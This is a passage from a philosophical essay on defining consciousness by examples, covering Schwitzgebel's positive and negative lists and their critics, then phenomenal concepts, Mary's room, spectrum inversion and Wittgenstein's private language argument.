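Some of the negative examples are bodily processes, such as the growth of fingernails, the absorption of fats in the intestines and the release of growth hormone in the brain. Others are things that most people would call mental. You may intend all morning to stop for lunch at 11:45 without experiencing the intention. You are always disposed to say "twenty-four" when asked what six times four is, but you rarely experience this disposition. If an experimenter shows you a picture for a few milliseconds and quickly masks it, you don't see the picture, though it may affect what you do later. You also don't feel the smoothness of a desk that you are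 only looking at.

A participant in an online forum demanded dozens of positive and negative examples of qualia. Schwitzgebel comes close, giving about two dozen positive examples and about a dozen negative ones.

Schwitzgebel uses "phenomenal consciousness" for the feature that sets the first list apart from the second. If several features do, he means the one that is most obvious in folk psychology. Folk psychology is people's everyday understanding of minds. The definition needs the word "obvious" because the positive examples share many features. Schwitzgebel published an early version of the paper as a blog post, *Phenomenal Consciousness, Conceptualized as Innocently as I Can Manage* (2016). The philosopher Josh Weisberg, commenting on the post, thought the definition sounded like "whatever" the examples have in common. Schwitzgebel answered that he meant only the obvious thing they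 have in common.

Schwitzgebel imagines teaching his eight-year-old daughter the word "rectangle" by drawing rectangles on the left of an envelope and other shapes on the right, all with a blue pen. She could decide that rectangles have to be on the left, or wonder whether a red one would count, but eight-year-olds don't usually think that way. A reader could likewise choose the feature of being conscious and within 30 miles of the Earth's surface, which fits every example of experience but is as contrived as Kripke's quus. Schwitzgebel asks readers not to look for such contrived features. He also asks them to put off analysing the feature they identify, since few people can analyse "furniture" but nearly everyone can recognise that a chair is furniture and a vacuum cleaner is not.

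### Room to wonder

Schwitzgebel's wonderfulness condition also requires that the concept leave people able to wonder, at least for a while, about cases the examples don't settle. He thinks people can sensibly ask whether snails are conscious. So "conscious" can't mean "sensitive to the surroundings", which would make snails conscious by definition, or "able to report on one's own mental processes by sophisticated introspection", which would make them unconscious by definition.

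People can wonder about a question even if its answer is already fixed, and they may stop wondering once they work it out. Schwitzgebel's example is the equation y = x² − 2x + 2. You can wonder where its curve crosses the x axis until you rewrite it as y = (x − 1)² + 1. A square is never negative, so y is never less than 1, and the curve never crosses the axis. In the same way, people can wonder whether consciousness is a brain process, though someone may later show that it is, and may even show that it had to be.

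### Instructions in place of a shared sample

Schwitzgebel can't hold up an experience the way a fruit seller can hold up a mangosteen, but he can tell people how to produce one. Anyone can read his instruction to press on closed eyes and see whether a reader follows it, but only that reader sees the phosphenes. In the story of the sealed boxes, he is like someone who can order the van to bring one fruit after another to every house but never sees what it delivers. He asks each owner what all the deliveries have in common.

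Schwitzgebel still relies on this method in *AI and Consciousness* (2026), where he asks readers to pinch the backs of their hands, hum a tune silently, and notice what goes through their minds when they imagine being asked to escort a peacock across the country. He concedes that a definition by example may seem unrigorous, but argues that scientific terms don't need a more precise definition if the target is clear, and that "shared paradigmatic examples can be sufficient".

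Calling examples of experience "shared" overlooks a difficulty. Schwitzgebel compares his method with teaching the word "pink" to someone whose language lacks it. The teacher shows her a pink pen, a pink shirt and a pink light, and some red and orange things for contrast. Teacher and learner look at the same shirt, but two people who pinch their own hands share only the instruction and its visible results. Schwitzgebel can ask readers to sort new cases, and their answers will be public, but he can't see what they base them on.

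The negative examples provide the contrast that was missing when an owner's box held only fruit. But most of them are like things that owners have heard about and never found in their boxes. People know about the release of growth hormone from biology, for example, but they can't attend to it and notice that it has no felt quality, because it never turns up in their experience.

A few examples of experience can be compared directly. If you look at a desk and then touch it, you can easily notice a difference in what you experience. But this method doesn't work when paying attention might itself create the experience. In *The Weirdness of the World*, Schwitzgebel (2024) compares this problem to a child opening the refrigerator door to check whether the light is always on. Likewise, if you check whether you can feel your feet in your shoes, you will feel them, but this doesn't tell you whether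 you felt them a minute ago. Researchers disagree about such cases, so Schwitzgebel leaves them off his lists of positive and negative examples.

### What the instructions produce in different people

Two people who press on their closed eyes may see different colours. As with the boxes of many fruits, this difference doesn't matter for defining the general word. The definition requires only that the instructions produce experiences in both people, and would fail completely only for someone who had no experiences.

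Schwitzgebel allows for blind or deaf readers, who cannot follow every instruction, and he hopes that everyone can manage at least one of the imagery tasks. A person with aphantasia in all the senses could manage none of them, but would still have sensations, emotions and thoughts as examples.

A person might also fail at a task without noticing. If you had asked Galton's correspondent, who thought the "mind's eye" was a figure of speech, to picture the Eiffel Tower, he would probably have thought about the tower and assumed he had done it. He would have been wrong about what an image is, but his thought about the tower would have been conscious, so it belongs on the positive list anyway. The definition can still work despite such a mistake because no single example is essential to it.

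On his website Reducing Suffering, the writer Brian Tomasik objects more generally to definitions that rely on a person's own case. He quotes Adriano Mannino, who said that he knows what pain is because he sometimes has it, and that "this" is what he means. Tomasik thinks pointing to one example would be an adequate way to define an electron, because all electrons are physically alike. But minds differ, so if Mannino means exactly this state, no other mind that differs even slightly can be in pain. If he means anything similar enough, he has to say how similar and in what respects.

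A varied list partly answers this. A headache, the taste of coffee and a dream about a monster are very different, so a word that covers all of them must allow for large differences. Your headache is presumably more like another person's headache than like your own dream, so if your headache and your dream share the relevant feature, it would be strange if the two headaches didn't. This reasoning applies best to people. Tomasik also quotes the philosopher and computer scientist Aaron Sloman, who asks whether a fly, a mouse and a person are in the same mental state when they are all aware of a moving object. A fly's awareness may differ from yours in ways that no two items on Schwitzgebel's list differ from each other.

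### Whether one category is obvious

Schwitzgebel's definition requires a single category to stand out to everyone who considers the examples. He admits that the examples fit at least two categories, consciousness in general and consciousness of things a person is paying attention to. Every positive example is something the reader attends to or once did, so the lists can't distinguish between the two. The same difficulty arises with the echidna, which could be a sample of a species or of a larger group.

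Schwitzgebel says he means whichever concept leaves more questions open, and he thinks it is also the more obvious one. His evidence is that people argue about whether there is consciousness without attention. If the word already meant "conscious and attended to", there would be nothing to argue about. A reader who found the narrower concept more obvious could still take him to mean that one. But he and the reader both understand the word "attention", so they could find out whether they mean the same concept by asking whether it is contradictory to say that somebody felt their feet without attending to them.

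Tomasik doubts that even Schwitzgebel's easy case, "furniture", is a single obvious category. Schwitzgebel had explained the word by listing examples such as tables, chairs and lamps, and had listed pictures among the things that are not furniture. Tomasik thought pictures did seem to be furniture, since they hang on walls as mirrors and some coat racks do. A dictionary he consulted includes movable ornamental articles in its definition. He also asks whether a bird's nest is furniture, or a digital chair in the computer game *The Sims*. He expects similar disputes about "consciousness", and he thinks its boundaries are much blurrier than Schwitzgebel suggests.

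Tomasik noticed that he disagreed with Schwitzgebel's list about pictures because he already knew the word "furniture". A person learning the word from the list would have accepted the exclusion of pictures and ended up with a slightly different meaning from Tomasik's, but they would still have agreed about tables and beds. People can share a word and differ at its edges, as the cook and the botanist do with "fruit", and a definition by examples works as long as they agree on the central cases. With "consciousness", a dispute about an edge case can be hard to classify. Tomasik and Schwitzgebel know everything relevant about pictures, so they must be disagreeing about the meaning of a word. Two people who disagree about whether you feel your feet all day might be disagreeing about the meaning of a word or about what you experience.

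Some evidence also suggests that the category is less obvious to people outside philosophy. According to SelfAwarePatterns' *Do regular people see a hard problem of consciousness?* (2023), a team that included the philosopher Edouard Machery asked people whether a deliberately simple robot could see red or feel pain. People without training in philosophy tended to say that it saw red but felt no pain, whereas philosophers tended to deny both. So seeing red and feeling pain may not seem like the same sort of thing to everybody. But people also say that an automatic door can see you coming, and those who used "see" in that sense were probably not talking about experience. Schwitzgebel asks an easier question: whether your own seeing and your own pain have something in common that the growth of your fingernails lacks.

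Frankish argued this point in a dialogue about an "Ordinary Person Keith". Downes.ca's *A dialogue with Ordinary Person Keith* (2023) summarises it as saying that people have no real answer when asked what their experiences have in common. To them, seeing blue is just seeing blue, and feeling pain is just feeling pain. Schwitzgebel replied that the term can stand for whatever these things have in common that the others lack.

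His reply assumes that the examples have something in common. But people's inability to name it is weak evidence that they don't, since most people would also struggle to say what chairs and lamps have in common. A better test is whether Ordinary Person Keith would sort new cases as other people do. He would presumably group an itch with seeing blue, and the work of his liver with the growth of his fingernails.

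Stephen Downes, who wrote the summary, asks what the point of the word is if scientists can describe what happens in the neurons. One use is to tell the scientists which neural events people want to know about.

### Whether the category is empty or a hodgepodge

Lists can fail even if everyone sorts things the same way. In *The Weirdness of the World*, Schwitzgebel defines a "planimal" as a biological category that includes oaks, trout and monkeys but not elms, salmon or apes. Nothing of biological interest unites the things on the first list, so there is no right answer to whether a snail is a planimal. He also imagines defining a "squangle" as "this sort of three-sided thing" while pointing at a square, a definition that contradicts itself. He doesn't think "consciousness" is like either word, but he admits it could be. When Weisberg asked whether people might one day discover that sensations,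 images and emotions share no single property, Schwitzgebel said this would be surprising but that he wouldn't rule it out.

Tomasik criticizes Schwitzgebel's definition but gives it some support, because he doesn't think consciousness is a hodgepodge in human beings. According to global workspace theory, a conscious signal is one that the brain broadcasts widely, and Tomasik says this already separates Schwitzgebel's positive and negative examples fairly well. Schwitzgebel tells readers not to pick out broadcasting as the feature, because it is a scientific discovery rather than something obvious. But people named gold long before they knew its chemistry, and the obvious feature might likewise turn out to be broadcasting.

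If no single feature unites the positive examples, that may also matter less than Schwitzgebel thinks. Wittgenstein argued that the things people call games have no feature in common, only overlapping similarities, yet people understand the word "game" well enough. If experiences are like games, "consciousness" could still have a shared meaning, but some questions about snail consciousness would have no definite answer.

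Tomasik's objections to the negative examples are more serious. He thinks it is premature to treat the release of growth hormone as definitely unconscious. Schwitzgebel wonders whether snails are conscious, and Tomasik finds it plausible that the part of the human brain that controls hormones is about as sentient as a snail. He also thinks that masked pictures are about as likely to count as conscious as the unattended feeling of your feet, because both probably involve weak local signals that never spread through the brain. If so, Schwitzgebel was inconsistent in leaving the feet off his lists as too contentious while listing masked pictures as a negative example. Neither hormones nor masked pictures appear among the negative examples in Schwitzgebel's 2026 book, which are all mental, such as your knowledge that pomegranates are red when you aren't thinking about pomegranates.

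Schwitzgebel foresaw that some negative examples might turn out to be conscious. He suggested that the word could then apply to the feature that the positive examples have and that people falsely assumed the others lacked. This seems reasonable if only one or two examples are wrong, just as people could name gold from a pile with some fool's gold in it. It is harder to accept if panpsychists are right that everything is conscious to some degree, because every negative example would then be mistaken. It would be as if the plum and everything else the trader refused to call a mangosteen had been mangosteens all along. People could still say that they had meant the thing they thought fingernails lacked, but they would have learned the word from a contrast that didn't exist.

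Tomasik also argues that consistent sorting doesn't show that a category is real. Members of the same religion, for example, will largely agree that people have souls and rocks don't, but it doesn't follow that souls exist.

The comparison is good, but it doesn't quite show what he wants. If someone defined "soul" only as the most obvious feature that people have and rocks lack, the word would probably refer to something real, such as having a mind or being alive. Believers in souls usually mean more than this, for instance that the soul survives death, and they didn't get that from comparing people with rocks. If souls don't exist, it is because nothing fits the extra description. So Schwitzgebel's lists may well pick out something real, but that isn't a reason to believe everything people say about it.

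### Beyond human minds

Nearly all of Schwitzgebel's examples come from human beings, and Tomasik thinks this makes it risky to call anything else conscious. He imagines training a computer to tell deciduous trees from evergreens using labelled pictures, and then showing it a dandelion. The computer might call the dandelion deciduous because its leaves look more like those of a deciduous tree, but its training gives little support for that answer. In Tomasik's view, asking whether an insect or a digital mind is really conscious is like asking whether a rock is a table because people have picnicked on it. Once you know all the facts about the rock, you can only decide whether to call it a table.

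Schwitzgebel assumes that people who disagree about whether machines could be conscious disagree about more than the meaning of a word. But in the same book, he tries to define "artificial intelligence" by listing familiar chatbots, game-playing programs and robots, and finds that the list is not enough. People can classify existing systems but have little idea how to classify future ones, such as devices that contain living nerve tissue. He thinks people understand "consciousness" better than they understand "artificial intelligence".

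Whether human examples settle which animals have experience may depend on what the examples have in common. If the common feature is a natural kind like gold, its nature determines which animals have it, even if no one ever finds out. If it is more like being a table, Tomasik is right. Two people can't tell which it is by comparing their lists, so they might agree on how to use the word "experience" for human beings without knowing whether the question of snail experience has an answer.

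### A definition that illusionists can accept

In his reply, Frankish welcomes Schwitzgebel's definition and says that it identifies an important everyday category, the one that theories of consciousness should explain. But he denies that it meets his challenge, which was to describe something that illusionists would have to deny but a physicalist could still believe in. Illusionists can accept everything in the definition. They agree that people have the mental states on the positive list and can recognise them by introspection. They can also agree that these states share a feature, which they think is whatever disposes people to judge, mistakenly, that the states have phenomenal properties.

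Schwitzgebel had tried to exclude illusionists with the wonderfulness condition. If "conscious" meant "disposed to judge that one has phenomenal properties", nobody could wonder whether snails are conscious, because snails presumably make no such judgements. But Schwitzgebel does wonder about snails, and even about whether the United States might be conscious as a group. This is a good reason to think the word doesn't *mean* a disposition to make judgements. It doesn't show that consciousness isn't such a disposition, since people could once wonder whether water was H2O even though it is. Schwitzgebel conceded to Weisberg that it is an open question whether conscious experience consists in dispositions to judge, though he doesn't favour that theory.

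So Schwitzgebel and Frankish can use the word for the same thing while disagreeing about its nature. Schwitzgebel compares this with ancient and modern astronomers, who had very different ideas about stars but could all refer to them. The ancients may have counted some planets as stars, and he takes this to show that a list of examples can contain mistakes and still be usable.

The philosopher François Kammerer, commenting on the early version, doubted that the definition is as innocent as it looks. He thinks that when people attend to their experiences and class them together, they either have some idea of what the experiences share or can merely recognise them. If they can merely recognise them, they have no grasp of what they are labelling, which doesn't fit how well people seem to know what an experience is. If they do have an idea, it may contain an assumption that Schwitzgebel wants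 to keep out, and Kammerer thinks it does. Like Kripke, he can't make sense of something that seems exactly like pain to a person but isn't pain, and he thinks this way of conceiving of experiences conflicts with physicalism.

Schwitzgebel answered that people implicitly know what their experiences have in common, but this knowledge need not include anything problematic. Kammerer's argument threatens Schwitzgebel's claim to have assumed almost nothing. It threatens shared meaning less, because if everyone's introspection misrepresents experience in the same way, everyone will be wrong about the same thing.

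Schwitzgebel (2020) warned against adding to the lists a claim that all experiences have, say, an "irreducible subjectivity". The addition may help if the claim is true, but readers who doubt it may no longer be sure what the word refers to. His 2026 book names ten features that a reasonable theorist might think every experience must have, including privacy and apparent irreducibility to anything physical. He argues that neither introspection nor analysis of the concept can show which of the ten are essential. Someone who learned the word from his lists can still ask whether experiences are private, whereas Dennett's strict sense of "qualia" includes privacy in the definition.

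## Pointing inward: acquaintance and phenomenal concepts

Schwitzgebel uses lists to show readers where to direct their attention. Some philosophers think a person can fix what a word or a thought refers to just by attending to an experience. This is private ostension, since nobody else can inspect the experience, and it is what Wittgenstein's diarist was trying to do.

The method seems to require special access to one's own experiences. In 1910 Bertrand Russell distinguished knowledge by description from knowledge by acquaintance. You know Cicero only by description, as the Roman orator who wrote certain speeches, but you are acquainted with the taste of the lemon in your mouth. Balog, in *Phenomenal Concepts*, reports that Russell also argued that people are acquainted only with, roughly, their own experiences. Philosophers now usually use "acquaintance" to mean a direct relation that rules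 out error, and some add that it reveals the essence of an experience to the person who has it.

### Mary's new concept

Modern defenders of private ostension mostly discuss concepts, the parts of thoughts, before turning to words. A phenomenal concept is a concept of a kind of experience. In their view, a person gains one by having the experience and attending to it.

Philosophers took up phenomenal concepts largely because of a thought experiment Frank Jackson published in 1982. Mary is a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and knows every physical fact about colour vision. When she leaves the room and sees something red, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. Jackson concluded that some facts about experience are not physical.

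Many physicalists reply that Mary learns an old fact in a new way, like someone who knows that Cicero was an orator and finds out that Tully was one. On this view, she already knew about a physical property under a scientific concept, and when she sees red she gains a phenomenal concept of the same property. The reply works only if she could not have had that concept in her room, so these physicalists need to explain how the experience supplies it.

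### How an experience could supply a concept

On Brian Loar's account, Mary gains an ability to recognise something. Sá Pereira (2016), in *What We Can Learn about Phenomenal Concepts from Wittgenstein's Private Language*, explains that people apply a recognitional concept directly to something they see "as being one of those", without relying on any theory. A diner who can recognise saffron in a dish, but knows nothing else about it, has a concept of this kind. If she mistakes turmeric for saffron, the cook can correct her, but nobody can correct Mary in this way. If Mary's ability alone settles which experiences her concept covers, she has the same problem as the diarist, because any experience she takes to be one of those will be one of those.

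David Papineau compared a phenomenal concept to a construction of the form "that experience: ---", in which the thinker fills the gap with a current experience or one recreated in imagination. Quotation marks work similarly, because you can refer to a word by putting the word itself between them. A person who thinks about the taste of lemon this way has the taste, or a copy of it, as part of the thought.

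Katalin Balog defends an account of the same type. If your finger tingles and you think "here it goes again", your concept and the tingle it refers to are both in your mind, which is never the case when you think about Cicero. But people also think about experiences they are not having. In one of Balog's examples, Mary thinks that Sam is tasting a lemon while she has no lemony taste herself. Balog suggests that Mary can think this only if she could recognise the taste, if she experienced it, as the one she had attributed to Sam.

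This condition seems better than requiring a copy in the imagination. Some people with aphantasia cannot imagine tastes at all, and on Papineau's account they could use their concept of the taste of lemon only while tasting lemon. But presumably they can still notice that a lemonade tastes wrong. Crane goes further and denies that any concepts recreate or simulate what they refer to.

Papineau later gave up the comparison with "that" for a different reason. The word can refer to something new each time, but a concept has to carry information from one occasion to the next. He came to think of a phenomenal concept as something like a file on a kind of experience. He also suggested that a first experience leaves a pattern in the brain, and that people classify later experiences by whether they match it.

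None of these accounts explains by itself which feature of the experience the concept refers to. In *The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief*, Chalmers (2003) concedes that the experience alone doesn't settle this. Two people with identical visual experiences might attend to the same red patch, and one might form a concept of an exact shade and the other a concept of something less specific. Chalmers attributes the difference to their "cognitive backgrounds". Attention can also fail to pick out any shade, as when his character Nancy tries to pick out the exact shade of a coloured square without noticing that its left and right halves differ slightly, so her "this shade" refers to nothing.

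Wittgenstein could have agreed with much of this, since he had argued that a hearer might share all the speaker's feelings about a circle and still misunderstand the word. He and Chalmers differ over where the background comes from. Wittgenstein thought people need a language for it, while Chalmers stays neutral about what it consists in.

### Four concepts of a red experience

Chalmers distinguishes four concepts of the quality of a red experience. The case of Norma and Abby, who are hypothetical spectrum inverts, shows how these concepts can refer to different qualities. Suppose nearly everyone is like Norma, and call the quality they get from Coke cans phenomenal red and the quality they get from Heineken bottles phenomenal green. Abby gets them the other way round. The table gives the quality each concept refers to.

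| Concept | How it picks out a quality | Norma, looking at a Coke can | Abby, looking at a Coke can | Abby, looking at a Heineken bottle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community concept (red<sub>C</sub>) | The quality that red things normally cause in people in my community | Phenomenal red | Phenomenal red | Phenomenal red |
| Individual concept (red<sub>I</sub>) | The quality that red things normally cause in me | Phenomenal red | Phenomenal green | Phenomenal green |
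| Demonstrative concept (E) | This quality, whichever it is | Phenomenal red | Phenomenal green | Phenomenal red |
| Pure concept, formed by attending to the can | The quality itself, conceived as the quality it is | Phenomenal red | Phenomenal green | Phenomenal green |

Abby's individual and pure concepts refer to the same thing throughout the table, but this could change. If an operation gave her Norma's colour vision, red things would start to cause phenomenal red in her. Her individual concept would eventually refer to phenomenal red, while her pure concept would still refer to phenomenal green. Mary could have the community and individual concepts in her black-and-white room, but not the pure concept.

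The pure concept, which Chalmers calls R in Mary's case, is easy to confuse with "this quality". Chalmers uses an example to separate them. Jill tells Jack that she is about to show him her favourite shape, then shows him a circle. Jack learns something when he thinks "this shape is a circle", because "this shape" would have referred to whatever shape Jill had shown him. In the same way, Mary learns something when she thinks that this quality is R.

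"Red experience" could express either the community concept or the individual one, and Chalmers doesn't decide between them. If Abby says "Coke cans give me red experiences", her statement is false on the community reading and true on the individual reading, and she has no way of noticing the difference. Chalmers cites Martine Nida-Rümelin's argument, from the genetics of colour blindness, that a small fraction of people may really be spectrum inverts like Abby.

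Chalmers thinks no public word expresses the pure concept. People always refer publicly to felt qualities through something else, such as the objects that cause them or the behaviour that goes with them. Mary can coin a word, "R", for her pure concept, but nothing ensures that others will use it with the same content. They can use it to mean the quality Mary experienced at a certain time, or whatever Mary means by it. Chalmers accepts that the resulting language is private in a limited sense, since only one person can use it with full competence. He allows a possible exception for concepts of how experiences resemble or differ from one another.

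Chalmers also imagines an Inverted Mary, who is physically identical to Mary but lives among people whose colour experiences are swapped. When both women leave their rooms, they say and do the same things but form different pure concepts. In Putnam's Twin Earth story, the two men in 1750 thought about their liquids in the same way, and only the liquids differed. Here the ways of thinking differ too. If Chalmers is right that this story makes sense, a complete physical description of two people would not by itself settle whether their private words meant the same.

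### Replies to Wittgenstein

Papineau (2011), in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Private Language Argument*, rejects Wittgenstein's argument because he thinks phenomenal concepts are inconsistent with it. His example is another of Nida-Rümelin's characters, Marianna, who leaves a black-and-white room like Mary's for a room with unlabelled patches of colour on the walls. She attends to a new experience and calls it "senso", without knowing that it is the experience of seeing red. She can now wonder whether everyone else she knows has had senso before.

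Papineau concedes that this looks just like the diarist's naming ceremony, because at that point nobody could check Marianna's later use of the word. He thinks her inability to tell anyone what "senso" means is superficial, since she can do so as soon as she learns which colour causes the experience. The important question for him is whether the word had a meaning before then. He reads Wittgenstein as saying that "S" meant nothing until the diarist found the link with the manometer, and he thinks this is too strict a requirement for meaning.

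According to Prinz and Pris, in *Phenomenal Concepts and Wittgenstein's Private Language Argument*, his reason is that reference doesn't depend on rules. He borrows the philosopher Ruth Millikan's idea that minds have a stock of ready-made categories. Someone with the category "animal species" can meet a horse and form a concept of horses, without any rule for using that concept. Marianna could likewise have a category for types of experience and form the concept senso from one example. Her later uses of it would be right if the experience was of the same type as the example, whether or not anyone could tell.

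This supplies a standard of correctness, because something could seem to Marianna to be senso without being senso. But the standard is only as definite as the types are. "Type of experience" leaves open whether senso is scarlet, red or any warm colour, just as "that kind of thing" was unclear for the echidna, so she would need more specific categories. Papineau has an advantage here as a physicalist, because he can say that types of experience have a physical nature that Marianna could be wrong about, as a prospector can be wrong about gold. Someone who thinks a quale is only how it feels can't say this.

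Prinz and Pris object that Marianna has no ready-made colour categories, since she has never seen a colour. This seems to miss the point of calling them ready-made. Their better objection is that these categories function as rules in Wittgenstein's sense, since he held that people can apply a rule to a new case without a further rule for applying it. If so, Papineau and Wittgenstein agree that naming needs a background, but disagree about whether a mind can have one before it has a language.

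Chalmers says he has seen no version of the private language argument that makes a strong case against his view. Some versions require a person to be able to recognise when they have reapplied a concept correctly. He thinks this is too strict, because a person could form a concept and die before using it again. In his view, it is enough that the concept could apply, truly or falsely, to other cases. For example, while Mary is looking at a rose, she can believe that her sister is having an R experience, and she may be wrong.

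He adds that Kripke's sceptic threatens phenomenal concepts no more than other concepts, and perhaps less. Kripke argued that no feeling, such as a special headache whenever you add, could settle what you mean by "plus". But if the concept is of the headache itself, the feeling is at least relevant to what the concept covers.

Chalmers also accepts that some beliefs cannot be false. If Mary forms R by attending to a quality and, in the same act of attention, thinks "this quality is R", she must be right. This sounds like Wittgenstein's man who proves that he knows his height by laying a hand on his head. Chalmers answers that Mary's belief isn't trivial, since it rules out every situation in which she is having a different experience. He agrees that nobody can form a belief like this about height, where the best available concept is one like "my height", and he infers that people must have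 a relation to their experiences that they don't have to their heights. He calls this relation acquaintance. A follower of Wittgenstein who doubts that there are any concepts like R has no reason to accept the inference. Chalmers says at the start that he is assuming experience cannot be reduced to physical or functional concepts, and that readers who disagree might want to stop reading there.

The diary remains a difficulty for Chalmers. Mary's belief is guaranteed by a kind of concept that lasts only as long as the experience. After that she has what he calls a standing concept, which is usually less precise, since people are bad at recognising an exact shade later. He doesn't analyse what determines the content of a standing concept, but suggests that it may be some mixture of faint remembered impressions and dispositions, including dispositions to recognise the quality. Kripke's sceptic,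 however, had argued that dispositions can't settle what a person ought to say. So Chalmers gives Mary a standard for thinking about her sister while she looks at the rose, but only sketches one for the diarist, who has to use Monday's sign on Thursday.

Sá Pereira thinks there is an earlier problem, because people have no inner sample to attend to. If you look at the sky and try to attend to the blueness of your experience, you end up attending to the blue of the sky. He concludes that you can know what your experience of blue is like only after learning that blue things usually cause it, which would leave people with only the community and individual concepts. The argument is plausible for the sky but less convincing for the colours you see when you press on your closed eyes, because then there is no external object to attend to.

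### Turning a private concept into a shared word

If Marianna did give "senso" a meaning, she could tell other people that it is the experience of seeing red, but their words would have to pick out the same quality as hers. *Rosenthal's Challenge to Phenomenal Concepts*, a post on the blog The Brains, raises a similar problem for pain. People apply the public concept of pain to others who moan and have visible injuries. If a phenomenal concept of pain applies only in one's own case, as the philosopher David Rosenthal's challenge assumes, it is hard to see how the two concepts pick out the same thing. Balog would reject the assumption, since in her example Mary applies her concept to Sam. But Mary could be wrong about Sam, and Chalmers accepts that the public and private concepts can apply to different things, as they do for Abby.

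The British philosopher Edward Craig argued that two people's words for their experiences can match without either person knowing it. You and a friend each coin a word for a quality of your own experience. If the two qualities are alike, and you both believe they are, Craig thinks you understand each other. He suggests that people generally make Hardy's assumption that similar circumstances bring similar inner states. On Craig's view, communication can succeed without anyone knowing that this assumption is true, but it does have to be true, and for Dalton and his friends it was false.

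In *Phenomenal Privacy, Similarity and Communicability*, Raleigh objects that there may be nothing to make it true that your experience resembles your friend's. Two of your own experiences can resemble each other because both appear within your point of view. If your experience and your friend's could not both appear within a single point of view, Raleigh thinks it is very hard to say what their resemblance would consist in. You can't appeal to what you would say if you had your friend's experience, because having it is supposed to be impossible.

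Two pebbles can be alike in size and weight even if nobody could ever compare them, but this doesn't answer Raleigh's argument, because on the view he is attacking, a felt quality has only its appearance. His argument doesn't affect people who reject that view. Physicalists can say that two experiences are alike if the relevant brain properties are, and anyone who thinks that two people with joined brains could feel the same sensation can deny that experiences are private in his sense.

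### Borrowing the concept from other people

Ball (2009), in *There Are No Phenomenal Concepts*, thinks people don't need to have had an experience to possess the concept of it. He starts from the philosopher Tyler Burge's example of a man who has arthritis in his ankles and comes to believe that he has it in his thigh too. His doctor tells him that arthritis occurs only in joints. Ball finds Burge's arguments decisive against the view that the man instead had his own concept, "tharthritis", which covers thighs as well. Even if the man had this concept, he could have had the ordinary one too. He and his doctor agreed that he had arthritis in his ankles, which would be strange if they had different diseases in mind. And when the doctor corrects him, he admits that he was wrong rather than complaining that she is quibbling about a word.

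The man has the concept by deference, because he relies on how other people use it to determine what it covers. Ball argues that Mary can do the same in her room. She can believe, as people outside do, that ripe tomatoes cause experiences of red, and that seeing red is more like seeing black than like hearing a trumpet. After she leaves, she can truly say that she used to wonder what it is like to see red and now knows, which suggests that she wondered about it with the concept she now uses. If she had gained a new concept on leaving, she would also have learned many other things then, such as that what it is like to see red is not a number. Ball finds this implausible, and thinks Mary had the concept all along and lacked only the images and memories that other people associate with it.

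If he is right, Jackson's argument fails too, because Mary could already grasp everything relevant in her room. Michael Tye, who had been a leading defender of phenomenal concepts, also gave them up in *Consciousness Revisited* (2009), where he argued that people can possess concepts of experience by deference. He thought Mary gains acquaintance with the quality itself, which is not knowledge of any new truth.

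According to Ball, even a privately coined word can spread in this way. Ned Block introduced "Q" for the property of feeling like a pain he was having at the time. Ball imagines a woman who has never felt pain. She could learn the word from Block, defer to him about its meaning, and believe that Q is painful.

But Putnam can defer to tree experts about elms because their knowledge doesn't depend on his. The woman can defer to Block about "Q" only if Block has already given it a meaning, and whether he could do so by attending to his pain is the question Wittgenstein raised. Chalmers suggested a related reply to Ball, that people can *fully* possess a phenomenal concept only if they have had the experience, while others possess it by deference. Ball denies that this rescues Jackson's argument, and he also argues that Mary could have the concepts through her own scientific theories, without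 a community. That would help only if science could pick out the felt quality from outside, which many believers in qualia deny.

Sharing a colour word with a whole community isn't always enough to settle which experience the word names. In a passage that Ball quotes, Block imagines that spectrum inversion is so common that no group forms a large majority. You and I could each insist that our own experience of tomatoes deserves the name "red", and neither of us would have the better argument. In Chalmers's terms, the community concept would not pick out any single quality, so Mary could not borrow a concept of one quality by deferring to everyone outside her room.

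Many readers probably first come to use "qualia" by deferring to other people's use of the word. Ball points out that philosophers who deny that there are any experiences must still have the concept, since otherwise they would not be disagreeing with anyone. But a student who defers to Block may end up with a different concept from one who defers to Dennett.

### Whether Kripke's argument needs private ostension

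*Consciousness and Private Ostension* (2020), an essay on the blog Divine Curation, argues that Kripke's well-known case against identifying the mind with the brain depends on private ostension. Kripke's argument concerns what he calls rigid designators, expressions that refer to the same thing in every possible situation in which they refer at all. "Cicero" is one, while "the last word of Julius Caesar" is not, since Caesar might have said something else. If two rigid designators refer to the same thing, they could not have referred to different things. So if "pain" and the name of some brain process are both rigid, and the process could have occurred without pain, then pain is not that process.

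The essay claims that people can fix what a rigid expression refers to only by an exhaustive definition or by pointing. A definition doesn't guarantee that anything fits it, yet believers in consciousness treat its existence as beyond doubt. The essay therefore concludes that they must be relying on pointing, which in this case can only be private. A physicalist who accepts Wittgenstein's argument could then reject Kripke's without denying that people are conscious.

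Rigidity doesn't require private ostension, because there is at least one other way to fix what a rigid expression refers to. On Kripke's account, "heat" is rigid even though people first picked heat out by a sensation. Chalmers says something similar about his community concept of phenomenal red. People pick out phenomenal red as the quality that red things normally cause, but the concept refers to that same quality even in a situation where red things never cause it. So "pain" could be rigid even though people learned it from grazed knees and groans.

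Kripke needs more than rigidity, however. Heat also seems able to occur without molecular motion, and he has to explain why this doesn't show that they are different. He says that people are really imagining something else that produces the sensation of heat, and that this explanation can't be repeated for pain, because anything that feels like pain is pain. But if "pain" meant only whatever state makes people groan and hold their jaws, a physicalist could say that Kripke's readers were imagining some other state that makes people groan, and the argument would fail. Kripke therefore needs people to be able to think of pain by how it feels, as they do with Chalmers's pure concept. This makes the essay nearly right, but the reason it gives is wrong.

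A concept of how pain feels can come from pointing inward with the help of public language. A child who learned "hurt" from adults can later attend to a pain, and she knows from the word what sort of thing to attend to. Wittgenstein's better-supported conclusion, that pointing inward can't name anything by itself, doesn't rule this out. To block Kripke's argument, a physicalist would need to show that nobody can think of a sensation by its feel at all.

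Physicalists who accept phenomenal concepts usually object at a different point. Papineau argues that calling pain a physical property doesn't deny that pain feels like something, because being in that physical state feels like something. On his view, it can seem possible to have the physical state without the feeling, or the feeling without the physical state, only because the scientific and phenomenal concepts are so different. Philip Goff, in *A posteriori physicalists get our phenomenal concepts wrong*, objects that this makes the concept of pain opaque, since thinking about pain in terms of how it feels would reveal nothing about what it is to feel pain. Papineau and Goff can agree that the phenomenal concept refers to pain and still disagree about how much it reveals about pain, and Kripke's argument depends on it revealing a lot.

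### Having an experience and knowing it

If Kripke is right about pain, there is no gap between an experience and how it seems. Shabasson (2024), in *Having Experience and Knowing Experience*, doubts that this idea is coherent. He separates an experience from the person's awareness of what it is like and asks whether the awareness could be mistaken.

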